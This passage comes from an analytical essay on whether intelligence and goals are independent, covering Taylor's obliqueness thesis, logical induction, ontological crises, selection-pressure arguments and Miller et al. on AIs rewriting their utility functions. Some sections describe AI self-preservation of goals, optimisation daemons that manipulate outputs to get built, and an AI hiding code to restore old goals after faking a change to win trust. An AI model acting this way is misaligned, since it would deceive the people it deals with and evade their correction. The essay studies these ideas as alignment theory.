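The argument also leaves open how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals can want more power and still refuse to sacrifice much of what else it values to get it. To reach Lučiūnas's conclusion that intelligence will only seek power, one would have to show that foresight removes all of an agent's other goals.

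Calling an agent with a short planning horizon "limited" doesn't show that it lacks an ability. The agent may be unable to predict anything beyond tomorrow, but it may also be able to predict the next thousand years and care only about tomorrow, in which case it may lack no ability.

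## How limited computation ties values to beliefs

Real agents have limited time and memory, so they can't work out everything that follows from what they already know. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis starts from this limit. It holds that rising intelligence changes values without making them all converge. She argues that agents don't generally divide into one part with fixed values and another with beliefs that improve with intelligence.

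Taylor's main target is the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, which she restates as a claim about the length of computer programs:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

If the shortest program for a planner takes 1,000,000 bits and a goal takes 1,000, an agent that combines them should take about 1,001,000 bits. Taylor expects some goals to add fewer than 1,000 bits because they reuse parts the mind already has. Her example is a mind that understands the world by building algebraic structures and looking for analogies between them. A goal about such structures might add only 50 bits, while a goal about something foreign to that mind would need all 1,000. If shorter programs are more likely to arise, minds of this kind will tend to have goals about algebraic structures.

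This is a good argument against statistical independence. Whether it refutes Arbital's version of the strong reading is less clear, because that version is only that having a goal adds no difficulty, and a goal that is easy to give an agent adds none. Many goals would also be easy to give a very capable planner. It would already need a detailed concept of a paperclip to predict what happens in offices, so its designers might only have to point to that concept.

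### Agents that can't calculate everything

An agent would have to compare every plan to maximise expected utility exactly. Ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion per second, so real agents use shortcuts.

Taylor argues that unintelligent agents will have beliefs and values far from the expected-utility ideal, and that highly intelligent agents will be closer to it. One reason is that others can exploit inconsistent preferences, such as those of a man who keeps paying to swap drinks. It would be awkward to build a highly intelligent agent with wildly inconsistent values, or an unintelligent one with perfectly consistent values. Taylor concludes that the strong reading is false and that even the weak reading is in doubt, because inconsistent values would limit an agent's intelligence.

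The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the expected-utility principle specifies which acts an agent should choose, not how it should find them. Someone out for a walk doesn't have to calculate the expected utility of every step. This partly answers Taylor, who can reply that the agent still needs some process for finding good acts, and that no feasible process will always find the best ones in a complicated world.

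The bigger problem is that consistency constrains the form of an agent's values much more than their content. An agent that values paperclips can be as consistent as one that values staples. Taylor accepts this, and it is one of her reasons for rejecting the diagonality thesis. So her argument gives some information about a superintelligence's values, but it doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser.

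Limited ability also restricts which goals an agent can represent. A worm with 302 neurons avoids places that are too hot or too cold, but it can't want a good job, because it has no concept of a job. One critic on the forum LessWrong says this kills the orthogonality thesis "stone-dead". The critic adds that more intelligence wouldn't completely solve the problem, because an agent is always smaller than the world it is in, and some concepts will be too large for the agent to represent.

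A reader replied that the strong reading already allows for a goal's own difficulty, which can include the complexity of its concepts. This seems right, and Armstrong had set aside goals that are too unwieldy for any agent. But the more kinds of difficulty a defender assigns to the goal, the less we can infer from the thesis about which goals an agent of a given intelligence can have. Taylor's examples involve ordinary values. Animals with very simple brains tend not to be social, so they are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and animals that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof.

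The same critic argues that selection shapes beliefs and goals together. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but the animals themselves want things like food and company, and they have the concepts they need to find them. On this view, beliefs develop because they serve goals, so the two can't vary independently. Another reader doubted that this applies to language models. A model trained to cheat on tests might describe itself sometimes as a security tester and sometimes as an over-literal genie, whichever was convenient. Both this suggestion and the extension from animals to AI are speculative. Even if the critic is right, the argument concerns the agents that selection tends to produce, so it doesn't settle what a designer could build.

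### Trading beliefs for values

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires who both fund research on AI alignment. April thinks the research has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001% but thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both expected values are a billion lives, so April and Autumn make the same donations, and nobody could tell from the donations which of them has the unusual belief and which has the unusual values.

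Taylor gives a general method for moving a difference from one side to the other. Suppose an agent doesn't know which world w it is in, and its action a can't affect this. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Now take any positive number f(w) for each world. Multiply the probability of each world by f(w), and divide by Z, the total of f(w) × P(w), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Then divide every utility in that world by f(w):

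P′(w) = f(w) × P(w) / Z

U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / f(w)

When we multiply P′ by U′, the two f(w)s cancel:

Σ P′(w) × U′(a, w) = (1/Z) × Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Every action's score has changed by the same positive factor, so the agent makes the same choice.

For example, suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely, and let f be 2 for rain and 1 for sunshine. The new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and utilities in the rain are halved:

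| | Original utility: rain, sun | Expected | New utility: rain, sun | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8, 4 | 6 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 0, 10 | 5 | 0, 10 | 3.33 |

The second agent thinks rain is more likely but cares less about what happens when it rains. Both agents take the umbrella. Taylor says one could even describe all agents as having the same utility function, with different beliefs about what produces utility.

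She then argues that intelligence obviously affects beliefs. If one can redescribe differences in belief as differences in value, it would be surprising if intelligence affected only the beliefs. She considers this argument weaker than the one about expected utility.

A commenter on the story of the billionaires thinks that exchanging probability for payoff stops working when new evidence arrives. Suppose a founder has a 10% chance of making $9 billion but treats it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Both are worth $900 million on average. The founder then gets good news that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. The true chance rises to about 18%, making the company worth $1.64 billion. The founder's figure rises only to about 95%, but it would have to reach an impossible 164% to match that value.

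The arithmetic is correct, but the founder has adjusted only one payoff. Suppose the founder could instead sell the idea for $1 billion. The founder should count the sale as worth $0.11 billion if the company would succeed, where f is 9, and $9 billion if it would fail, where f is 1/9. After the good news, the company is then worth $0.95 billion and the sale $0.58 billion, instead of their true values of $1.64 billion and $1 billion. In both calculations, the company is now worth 1.64 times as much as the sale, whereas before the news the sale was worth more.

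An ideal reasoner could therefore keep the altered beliefs and values forever without making a different choice. This is a difficulty for Taylor's argument, because f never changes. The reasoner's starting beliefs and utilities stay fixed together, and only the evidence changes. Taylor anticipates a similar objection, that some part of an agent's beliefs might stay fixed along with its values, but she doubts that real agents divide so neatly into fixed and changing parts.

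But real agents have a practical reason to keep beliefs and values separate. A founder who used the altered figures would have to revalue every other option in every possible world. The same commenter notes that, with a limited model of the world, changing one probability also disturbs others, and that nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probabilities and utilities than to get each right individually. So the exchange may matter less for limited agents than for the ideal ones in the proof.

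It also concerns how we describe an agent, not what the agent will do. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one participant calls the choice of description "all interpretation", because the behaviour stays the same. Another replies that the choice matters for Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Suppose such an AI found that alignment research had a 0.001% chance of working, and replaced both billionaires' estimates with this figure. April would stop funding it, because she could save more lives by fighting malaria, but Autumn would continue. The AI would need to know which of their differences came from mistakes and which from values, and their past donations wouldn't reveal this.

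Taylor thinks the example of aliens who pay for paperclips relies on the same exchange, because it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief. A more intelligent worker might revise that belief after learning more about which aliens were honest or what they were likely to reward. Taylor takes this as a sign that final goals would change too, but this seems to take the comparison too far. A worker who discovers that the aliens are frauds will stop making paperclips, but a paperclip maximiser wasn't making them for pay. Both do have to decide what counts as a paperclip, though, and either might decide differently after learning more.

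### Guessing at mathematics

The fixed package of beliefs and values describes a reasoner that sees every logical consequence at once. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), which Taylor co-wrote, shows how unrealistic this is. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rest of mathematics, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can only guess, and would sensibly give 7 a probability of 10%.

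Logical induction is a method for making and improving such guesses. It works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability that it is. If shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling for 50 cents across many distant digits, a trader could sell them and make money about nine times out of ten. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

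*Logical Induction* (2016), the full version of the paper, explains how to build a logical inductor. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it would gain nothing by trading. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets such prices for it, while a theorem prover works through the statements one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each price eventually settles and that the final prices are consistent with each other. If the theory can neither prove nor disprove a statement, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

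Taylor concludes that logical inductors don't all converge, since they can settle on different prices for undecidable statements. This counts against the diagonality thesis. She also concludes that these prices don't work like a fixed set of values. They tend to change over time as the inductor makes them fit its other beliefs, and nobody can generally tell in advance which statements are undecidable. She adds that researchers tried for some time to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary Bayesian updating, and failed.

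To connect this with goals, she suggests adding symbols to the theory to represent utility. Suppose an inductor assigns 80% probability to "everything that holds sheets of paper together is valuable" and 30% to "staples are valuable". When it proves that the first statement implies the second, it can't keep both numbers. It might raise the second to 80%, lower the first to 30%, or settle on something in between. Thinking has changed what the agent values, but logic alone doesn't determine the result, so another inductor could settle on different numbers.

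The example works because nobody has defined "valuable". If the designers supplied a complete program for scoring outcomes, more thought would improve the inductor's estimates of the scores without changing the scores. One reader pointed out that if the best way to achieve a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the difficulty comes from the goal itself, so the strong reading already allows for it. A person paid by aliens to achieve the goal would face the same difficulty. Logical induction is therefore a plausible model of agents whose values are partly unspecified, which surely include humans, but it doesn't show that every agent must be like this.

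Taylor also argues that simple attempts to separate beliefs from values tend to fail given enough computing power. A system that searches a huge number of programs for good predictors may find one that has its own goals and chooses its predictions to serve them. For instance, a trader in a logical inductor might manipulate prices to get someone to build it in the real world. Researchers call such programs optimisation daemons. They are a serious problem for designers, but if the same defences would protect a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, daemons make any capable agent harder to build and don't favour one goal over another. One reader was confident that such defences are possible. Taylor thinks a workable division between beliefs and values, if there is one, will be very different from the simple version.

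### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A complete scoring program still has to refer to something. Theorists usually define a utility function over the things in an agent's ontology. If the agent adopts a better model of the world, the things it cares about may not appear in the new model.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that believes in classical physics, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own observations, as Hutter did with AIXI, but de Blanc objects that we want the agent to change the world and not just the signals it receives.

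His solution is to translate each state in the new model into one or more states in the old one, and then apply the old utility function:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

Here φ(r | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state r. A computer searches for the translation that lets each model simulate the other most accurately.

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. It matches the second place with the old second and the fourth with the old third. The middle place has no clear counterpart, so it counts as about half the old second place and half the old third.

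The result would be less reassuring if the agent had wanted to stand in the old third place. That place was both third from the left and second from the right, but these are different places in the new corridor. The translation gives a utility of 1 to the place second from the right and about 0.5 to the place third from the left. This is a reasonable answer, but the original goal did not determine it, because the agent had never needed to distinguish the two descriptions.

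De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Taylor's deeper objection is that new theories often contradict old ones, as relativity contradicts Newton, rather than only adding detail, which would make translation easy. When theories conflict, any translation has to distort something. She compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected differently, and trying to line up the old plan with the new one. Researchers could look for the translation with the least distortion, but they would first have to choose how to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks that choice looks more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

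She concludes that intelligence affects goals through ontology. More intelligent agents tend to have more accurate ontologies, and some goals are more natural in one ontology than in another. She suggests that paperclips are most natural to agents of roughly human intelligence.

This is the best of her arguments against the strong reading, because Arbital accepts that a special difficulty in keeping a goal would count against the thesis. But the difficulty is easy to exaggerate. People could still recognise paperclips after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. The old concept still works well for ordinary objects and becomes unclear only in unusual cases, such as a paperclip made of a few dozen atoms or one in a simulation. However, a maximiser has a strong reason to look for unusual cases, since tiny paperclips use less material. Two agents that agreed about every paperclip on Earth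 could therefore fill the universe with quite different things.

More recent work tries to identify which concepts will survive a change of ontology. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the two sets. Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, only if her variable meets two conditions:

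- Once you know its value, neither set of observations tells you anything more about the other.
- You can work out its value from either set alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Once you know the temperature, the details of one portion of the gas give you no information about the details of another, and you can work out the temperature from any large enough portion. The second condition is necessary because Bob might use either set of observations as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can work out her variable from each set. The theorem also has a version for variables that meet the conditions only approximately.

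If they are right, de Blanc's agent was lucky to care about temperature. The design of a mass-produced paperclip might also qualify, since you can learn it from any two batches from the same factory. The number of paperclips in a warehouse would not, because looking at one half of the warehouse doesn't tell you how many are in the other. An agent that had kept the concept of a paperclip could still count them.

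Wentworth and Lorell say that the variables the theorem requires don't always exist. They also assume that the two agents make the same predictions about the observations in question, whereas scientists often adopt a new theory because it makes different predictions. As evidence that concepts often match in practice, they mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that separate neural networks develop similar internal representations. A sceptic could reply that these networks learn from much the same human writing and photographs, so their agreement is weak evidence about a mind with a very different source of knowledge.

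*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* adds that an agent has a reason to build its goals around concepts that will keep working as it learns. This would make its goals more stable, but it would also favour some goals over others, which is part of what Taylor claims. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the opposite extreme, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. In that case, designers could not give the AI human values, or even rely on it to follow instructions as people meant them.

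### Symmetries and human values

Taylor also thinks that intelligent agents notice more symmetries, cases in which two things they valued differently turn out to be alike. For example, some people believe they will survive only if their body keeps the same atoms. But atoms of the same kind are physically indistinguishable, so exchanging two of them leaves the physical state unchanged. A utility function that scores the person's life highly before the exchange and poorly afterwards would have to give the same state two scores.

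Taylor's other examples involve conflicts between intuitions. Most people would accept any number of dust specks in strangers' eyes to save one person from torture. Others have argued that this is a mistake, because it is hard to write a utility function that fits this preference and doesn't have horrible consequences in other cases. Taylor reports this argument without defending it. Many people also accept the premises of an argument in population ethics but reject its conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, much happier one. They have to either reject a premise or accept the conclusion, and the argument doesn't settle which.

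According to Taylor, people who have thought more about these questions are more likely to accept the surprising answers, and this change is hard to describe as learning new facts while keeping the same values. But the example of the atoms does seem to fit that description, since someone may have wanted to survive all along and been wrong about what survival requires. People who study such puzzles may also have had unusual values to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't show that thinking changed their values. Even if it did, human values are unusually tangled, and an agent that only counts paperclips has far fewer intuitions to reconcile.

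Taylor doubts that the human brain has a separate component for values. What looks like one may already reflect a lot of experience, as a chess player's feeling that a position is promising does. People also form values partly through language and argument. She cites the philosopher Peter Singer, whose reflection on morality changed what he said and what he did. She accepts that a superintelligence might still be built differently, but concludes that human beings may have no fixed set of values for such a machine to copy.

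### How much this matters for alignment

Taylor guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, where 90 means full independence and 0 means that all highly intelligent agents end up with the same values. She says she doesn't know exactly what the angle measures. One reader suggested 60 degrees. Nobody has proposed how to measure such an angle, so the numbers are mainly a way of expressing attitudes.

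Wei Dai asked Taylor what difference her thesis makes in practice. He argued that if superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, and only some of those values match ours or what ours should be, then aligning AI seems as important as ever. Taylor replied that alignment is less important, because we have less influence over the outcome and can pass on only a translation of our values. She thinks it is probably impossible to give a superintelligence the values people have now, and prefers to focus on modest increases in intelligence that people can evaluate as they happen.

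Dai also questioned her confidence that no good translation exists. He thought someone might still find a general method for moving from one ontology to another, and he considered past failures very weak evidence against this. Taylor says she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory method. I think Dai has the stronger argument only on the narrower point that people could have good reason to influence a superintelligence's values even if those values changed a great deal. An imperfect translation of human values could be far better for people than a faithful translation of a paperclip maximiser's.

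## Whether competition and self-modification change goals

Taylor's argument is about what happens to an agent's values as it thinks. Nick Land makes the bolder causal claim that competition pushes the values of all agents in the same direction. This claim doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. Even if someone built a brilliant paperclip maximiser, Land would expect such machines to lose eventually to machines that pursue intelligence for its own sake.

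### Land's claim

Bostrom counts survival and gathering resources as convergent instrumental goals. Land thinks such goals are the only final goals that last. In his view, every final value in nature began as a useful means and was then exaggerated. He considers intelligence the most useful means because it improves all the others, so he expects an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence to beat one that serves an outside goal.

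Biology gives some support to the idea that means can become ends. Sweet foods gave our ancestors energy, and people now enjoy sweetness for its own sake, even in drinks without calories. But the same evolutionary history also left people with a love of music, friends and chess, so it doesn't show that intelligence will prevail over other ends.

A drive for self-preservation also depends on what the agent counts as itself. Bostrom points out that software agents could switch bodies, swap memories and copy themselves, so keeping the same goals might be a key part of their survival. In that case, a paperclip maximiser that tried to survive would also try to keep its goal of making paperclips.

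Land also adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill "the will to think". He says anyone who argues against it is already trusting thought to settle the question. But a person can trust their reasoning about the risks of a pill without valuing extra intelligence above everything else.

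A paperclip maximiser would decide whether to take the pill by comparing how many paperclips it expects with and without it. Suppose it will make 100 without the pill. With the pill, it will make 1,000 if it still wants paperclips afterwards and none if it doesn't. It should take the pill if the chance of keeping its goal is above 10%. If the chance is 20%, it expects 200 paperclips and takes the pill, despite an 80% chance that it will stop wanting paperclips. So an agent can lose its goal through a decision that made sense given that goal. But this gives no reason to think that the new goal will be intelligence.

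### A version that accepts the weak reading

In April 2026 a blogger who writes as lumpenspace restated Land's argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace accepts the weak reading, and agrees that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. What lumpenspace rejects is the expectation that a machine which keeps improving itself will stay attached to a narrow goal that it happened to acquire in training. Such a machine would have to:

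- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes;
- go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that this goal was an accident;
- resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable;
- defend its future against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

Rivals that value intelligence itself would avoid some of this work, so lumpenspace expects them to win.

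The essay's title is a little misleading. A critic in the discussion objected that the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis concerns what someone who thoroughly understood minds could build from scratch, and that competition of course makes some goals more common than others. The critic is right about Arbital's version. Lumpenspace's argument bears more directly on whether intelligence and goals are statistically independent, because it is about which agents arise and survive. The argument works only if goals vary between agents, narrow goals put agents at a disadvantage, competition lasts long enough for that disadvantage to matter, and the agents that replace the losers are the ones that value intelligence.

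### Where the variation would come from

Animals can't avoid having offspring that differ from them, but an AI might be able to copy itself exactly, and would usually want to. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to the goal. Bostrom calls this reason goal-content integrity.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its goals to make an impression on others, or because others care what its goals are. It might have the final goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. People sometimes choose to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. In each case the agent has its own reasons for the change, so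 these changes produce much less variety in goals than random mutation would.

Goal-content integrity also assumes that the part of the agent that protects its goal stays in control. In the debate about lumpenspace's essay, Taylor described a mind in which a simple component scores possible futures while the other components become more intelligent. The other components might develop their own drives and find ways around the scoring component, much as people use birth control to get around the drives that evolution gave them. The goal could then lose its influence without the agent deciding to give it up. This seems a more plausible source of change than copying errors, but it depends on the machine's design.

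Human developers also create variation, and at present they control most of the selection. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a report from the research network HUN-REN, evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and design its own improvements instead of waiting for useful mutations. Steels finds the potential speed of such evolution deeply alarming.

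Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current AI development is more like domestication, because humans set the benchmarks and decide which systems reproduce. However, Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that superintelligent AIs could be gravely dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without supervision. Land's argument depends on something like this feral competition, because a breeder can preserve a narrow goal indefinitely by selecting for it, as people have done with dogs that fetch.

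### What it costs to keep a narrow goal

Since translating a goal into a new ontology can be difficult, lumpenspace argues that an agent with a narrow goal pays a kind of tax that its rivals avoid. Even a tiny tax can be decisive if the agent pays it in every round of competition. Suppose each round leaves agents with narrow goals 0.1% poorer relative to their rivals. If the two groups begin with equal resources, the ratio between them after n rounds is

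0.999ⁿ

The group with narrow goals has about 90% as much as its rivals after 100 rounds, 37% as much after 1,000, and 1/22,000 as much after 10,000.

Lumpenspace doesn't measure this tax, and it could be close to zero. A paperclip maximiser can store its description of a paperclip while it builds power stations, and translate it into its latest theory of physics only when it is ready to make paperclips. It can also value intelligence highly as a means to making them. If it behaves exactly like an intelligence seeker for as long as the competition lasts, selection can't favour either one, because a goal affects an agent's success only by changing what the agent does.

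Lumpenspace replies that an agent might treat intelligence as a means for a while, but that this arrangement has to survive reflection, new ontologies and unforeseen dangers. The reply has some merit, because an animal that wanted only descendants, and had to work out each time that eating would help, would probably make more mistakes than one that felt hungry. But the advantage of wanting useful things directly should shrink as agents get better at reasoning, and lumpenspace's argument is about agents that reason extremely well.

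A narrow goal can also save effort. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, an agent built for one reward function doesn't need to learn about features of its environment that don't affect that reward, and it can exploit patterns in its particular problem. This helps a specialist more than a machine that is trying to conquer the galaxy. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake must also decide what counts as intelligence, which is a less settled concept than "paperclip". One critic of the essay pointed out that an agent can become more intelligent in endlessly many ways, so two agents with this goal could still turn the universe into very different things.

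Lumpenspace's main evidence that goals broaden as minds improve comes from human history. An urge to explore the next valley led people to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a desire for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. This is good evidence that goals can broaden, but people also kept their interest in food and sex, as lumpenspace acknowledges, and their goals broadened in many different directions. A reader observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics. Lumpenspace answered that a university course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. That is true, but it also means that human examples provide little evidence about the much larger change lumpenspace predicts.

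### An agent with no rivals

If competition ends early, a small disadvantage may not matter, because an agent that is 10% behind in one respect can still win by starting first. Bostrom calls a superintelligence a singleton if it has no significant rivals and can therefore decide global policy alone. Lumpenspace admits that a singleton could lock in a stupid goal, and calls this possibility the real crux of the debate.

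The reply is that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, manage its resources, watch for threats it can't fully model, and police its descendants. But a singleton that did this work slightly inefficiently would have no rival to replace it, though it might make fewer paperclips. It might even limit its own progress, since Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its stability could avoid technologies that might threaten it.

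The best part of lumpenspace's reply is the argument that competition could begin again among an agent's descendants. An agent spread across many star systems can't supervise all its copies closely, because signals between them take years. Whether the copies competed would depend on how reliably they preserved their shared goal.

Lumpenspace also finds it contradictory to imagine a machine that is reflective enough to defeat everyone else but never notices that its goal is only a product of its training. But the machine could notice this and not mind. People can learn that evolution gave them their love for their children and go on loving them just as much.

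Less intelligent machines could still be dangerous. Lumpenspace thinks most of the near-term danger comes from brittle systems that have access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money, and that could do enormous damage without reflecting on their goals.

### Who would replace the losers

One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their particular surroundings. The commenter imagined huge numbers of small AI agents that reproduce quickly with very few resources and copy useful tricks from competitors. These agents might beat very intelligent ones by being fast, numerous and varied. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply works for ants, but it doesn't really address agents that can also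 change quickly.

Another participant in the debate made a more general objection. Thinking uses energy, so selection removes intelligence that doesn't pay for itself. For example, suppose an agent of intelligence I collects 10√I units of energy a day and uses I units to run its mind. Its daily surplus is

10√I − I

The surplus is highest when I is 25, where the agent collects 50 units and keeps 25. When I is 100, it collects 100 units and uses them all for thinking. If a new source of energy doubled the amount collected at every level of intelligence, the best value of I would rise to 100. Such discoveries might explain why intelligence has sometimes increased over evolutionary history, but if they eventually run out, the pressure to become more intelligent will end too.

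In the worst case, the winners would be locust-like space probes that copy themselves and have just enough intelligence to spread and use up the available energy. Selection can even favor less intelligence, as in Bostrom's example of the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Taylor replied that competition creates an ecosystem with many levels of intelligence, and that the winning groups would probably include some very intelligent members, because a large fleet of probes is of little use with a bad military strategy. Lumpenspace added that being intelligent means being able to think hard when necessary, not doing so all the time. Both replies are sensible, but they fit the view that intelligence is a means at least as well as they fit Land's. An agent that uses its intelligence only where it helps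 will do better than one that wants more of it regardless. Wanting intelligence for its own sake also diverts resources from competing, and in this example an agent that raised I to 100 for that reason would have none left.

Lumpenspace lists five findings that would count against the essay's view or make it less reassuring:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.
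- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards expanding their options.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can have any effect.

lumpenspace deserves credit for including a list of tests in the essay, although one reader had trouble making the claims concrete enough to bet on. The tests also don't always distinguish between goals changing and goals converging. A machine that stopped caring about paperclips and took up sculpture would pass on none of its original goal, but it would be no closer to Land's prediction. Experimenters could learn more by starting many systems with different goals, letting some of them compete, and then offering each survivor a large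 amount of what it originally wanted in return for permanently giving up some of its intelligence. If Land is right, the survivors of long competition should tend to refuse.

### Changing a goal to get a better deal

An agent that has to deal with other agents may have a reason to rewrite its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that are likely to cover most such cases: the agent expects the change to leave it better off by its present utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

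In one example, an AI wants a person called Alice to be nice to it. Suppose the AI is a paperclip maximiser and her help would let it make 100 extra paperclips. It promises her a reward, and giving it to her would mean making 30 fewer paperclips. Helping takes Alice 10 units of effort, and the reward is worth 20 to her.

| Outcome | Extra paperclips | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice refuses | 0 | 0 |
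| Alice helps and the machine pays | 70 | 10 |
| Alice helps and the machine doesn't pay | 100 | −10 |

Once Alice has helped, the machine prefers 100 paperclips to 70, so it won't pay. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, and the machine gets nothing. Suppose the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Cheating is then worth only 50 and paying is worth 70, so it will pay. If Alice can check that the change is real, she helps, and the machine gets 70 paperclips instead of none.

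With these numbers, Alice should help if she thinks the change is more likely than not to be real. But the machine would do better if it could fool her and keep all 100 paperclips. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and many AIs to make their goals easier to verify. They also describe how an AI might cheat by hiding a program that later restores its old utility function. After the change, the AI would no longer want its old utility function back, so it would spend resources searching for programs its earlier self had hidden.

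The machine doesn't always need to change its goal. It could give Alice's reward to a trusted third party in advance, or rely on its reputation. Miller and colleagues accept that reputation can reduce the benefit of rewriting a goal, but say it may not be enough when a single betrayal is very profitable. An AI that can regain trust by modifying itself also has less to lose from damaging its reputation.

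An AI also wouldn't want to become honest in every situation. For example, it might defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone but destroys a weak one, in which case the AI loses 100. If the attacker can't tell which it faces, it raids the fields, and the AI loses 10. If everyone knows the AI can lie, nobody believes what it says, and it always loses 10. If it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so silence reveals that the castle is weak. It then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average.

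A reputation for stubbornness can also benefit an agent. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents will get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could even make itself hate green paperclips, so that the enemies make green paperclips to hurt it and thereby serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

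A series of such changes can undo the original goal completely. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless they both learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. Suppose war would leave 40 of each product, while giving in would leave 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared utility function scores these outcomes as

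war: ½ × 40 + ½ × 40 = 40

giving in: ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50

so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although both changes were improvements by the utility function it had at the time. It could have protected itself by agreeing, at the first change, never to accept another that was worse by its original utility function.

Miller and colleagues think this pressure could become extreme in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, don't coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each can gain an advantage by caring a little more about being a good ally and a little less about its original goal. Eventually the original goal may have almost no weight, unless the AIs can agree on a limit and enforce it.

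Competition still might not produce a single set of values. Suppose that when an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gains 4 and the passive one gains nothing. Two passive agents gain 2 each, and two aggressive agents lose 2 each. If x is the share of aggressive agents, their average result is 4 − 6x, and the average for passive agents is 2 − 2x. These are equal when x is ½. If either type became more common than that, the other would do better, so both would persist.

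Miller and colleagues regard their cases as counterexamples to "strong" orthogonality, but they use "strong" differently from Arbital. They mean that, in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. A clearer name would be the every-environment thesis. Their "weak" thesis, which they don't dispute, says only that each combination is possible in some environment. They also say that the strong thesis holds for an AI far more powerful than everything around it, so their cases don't make a paperclip-making singleton any less possible.

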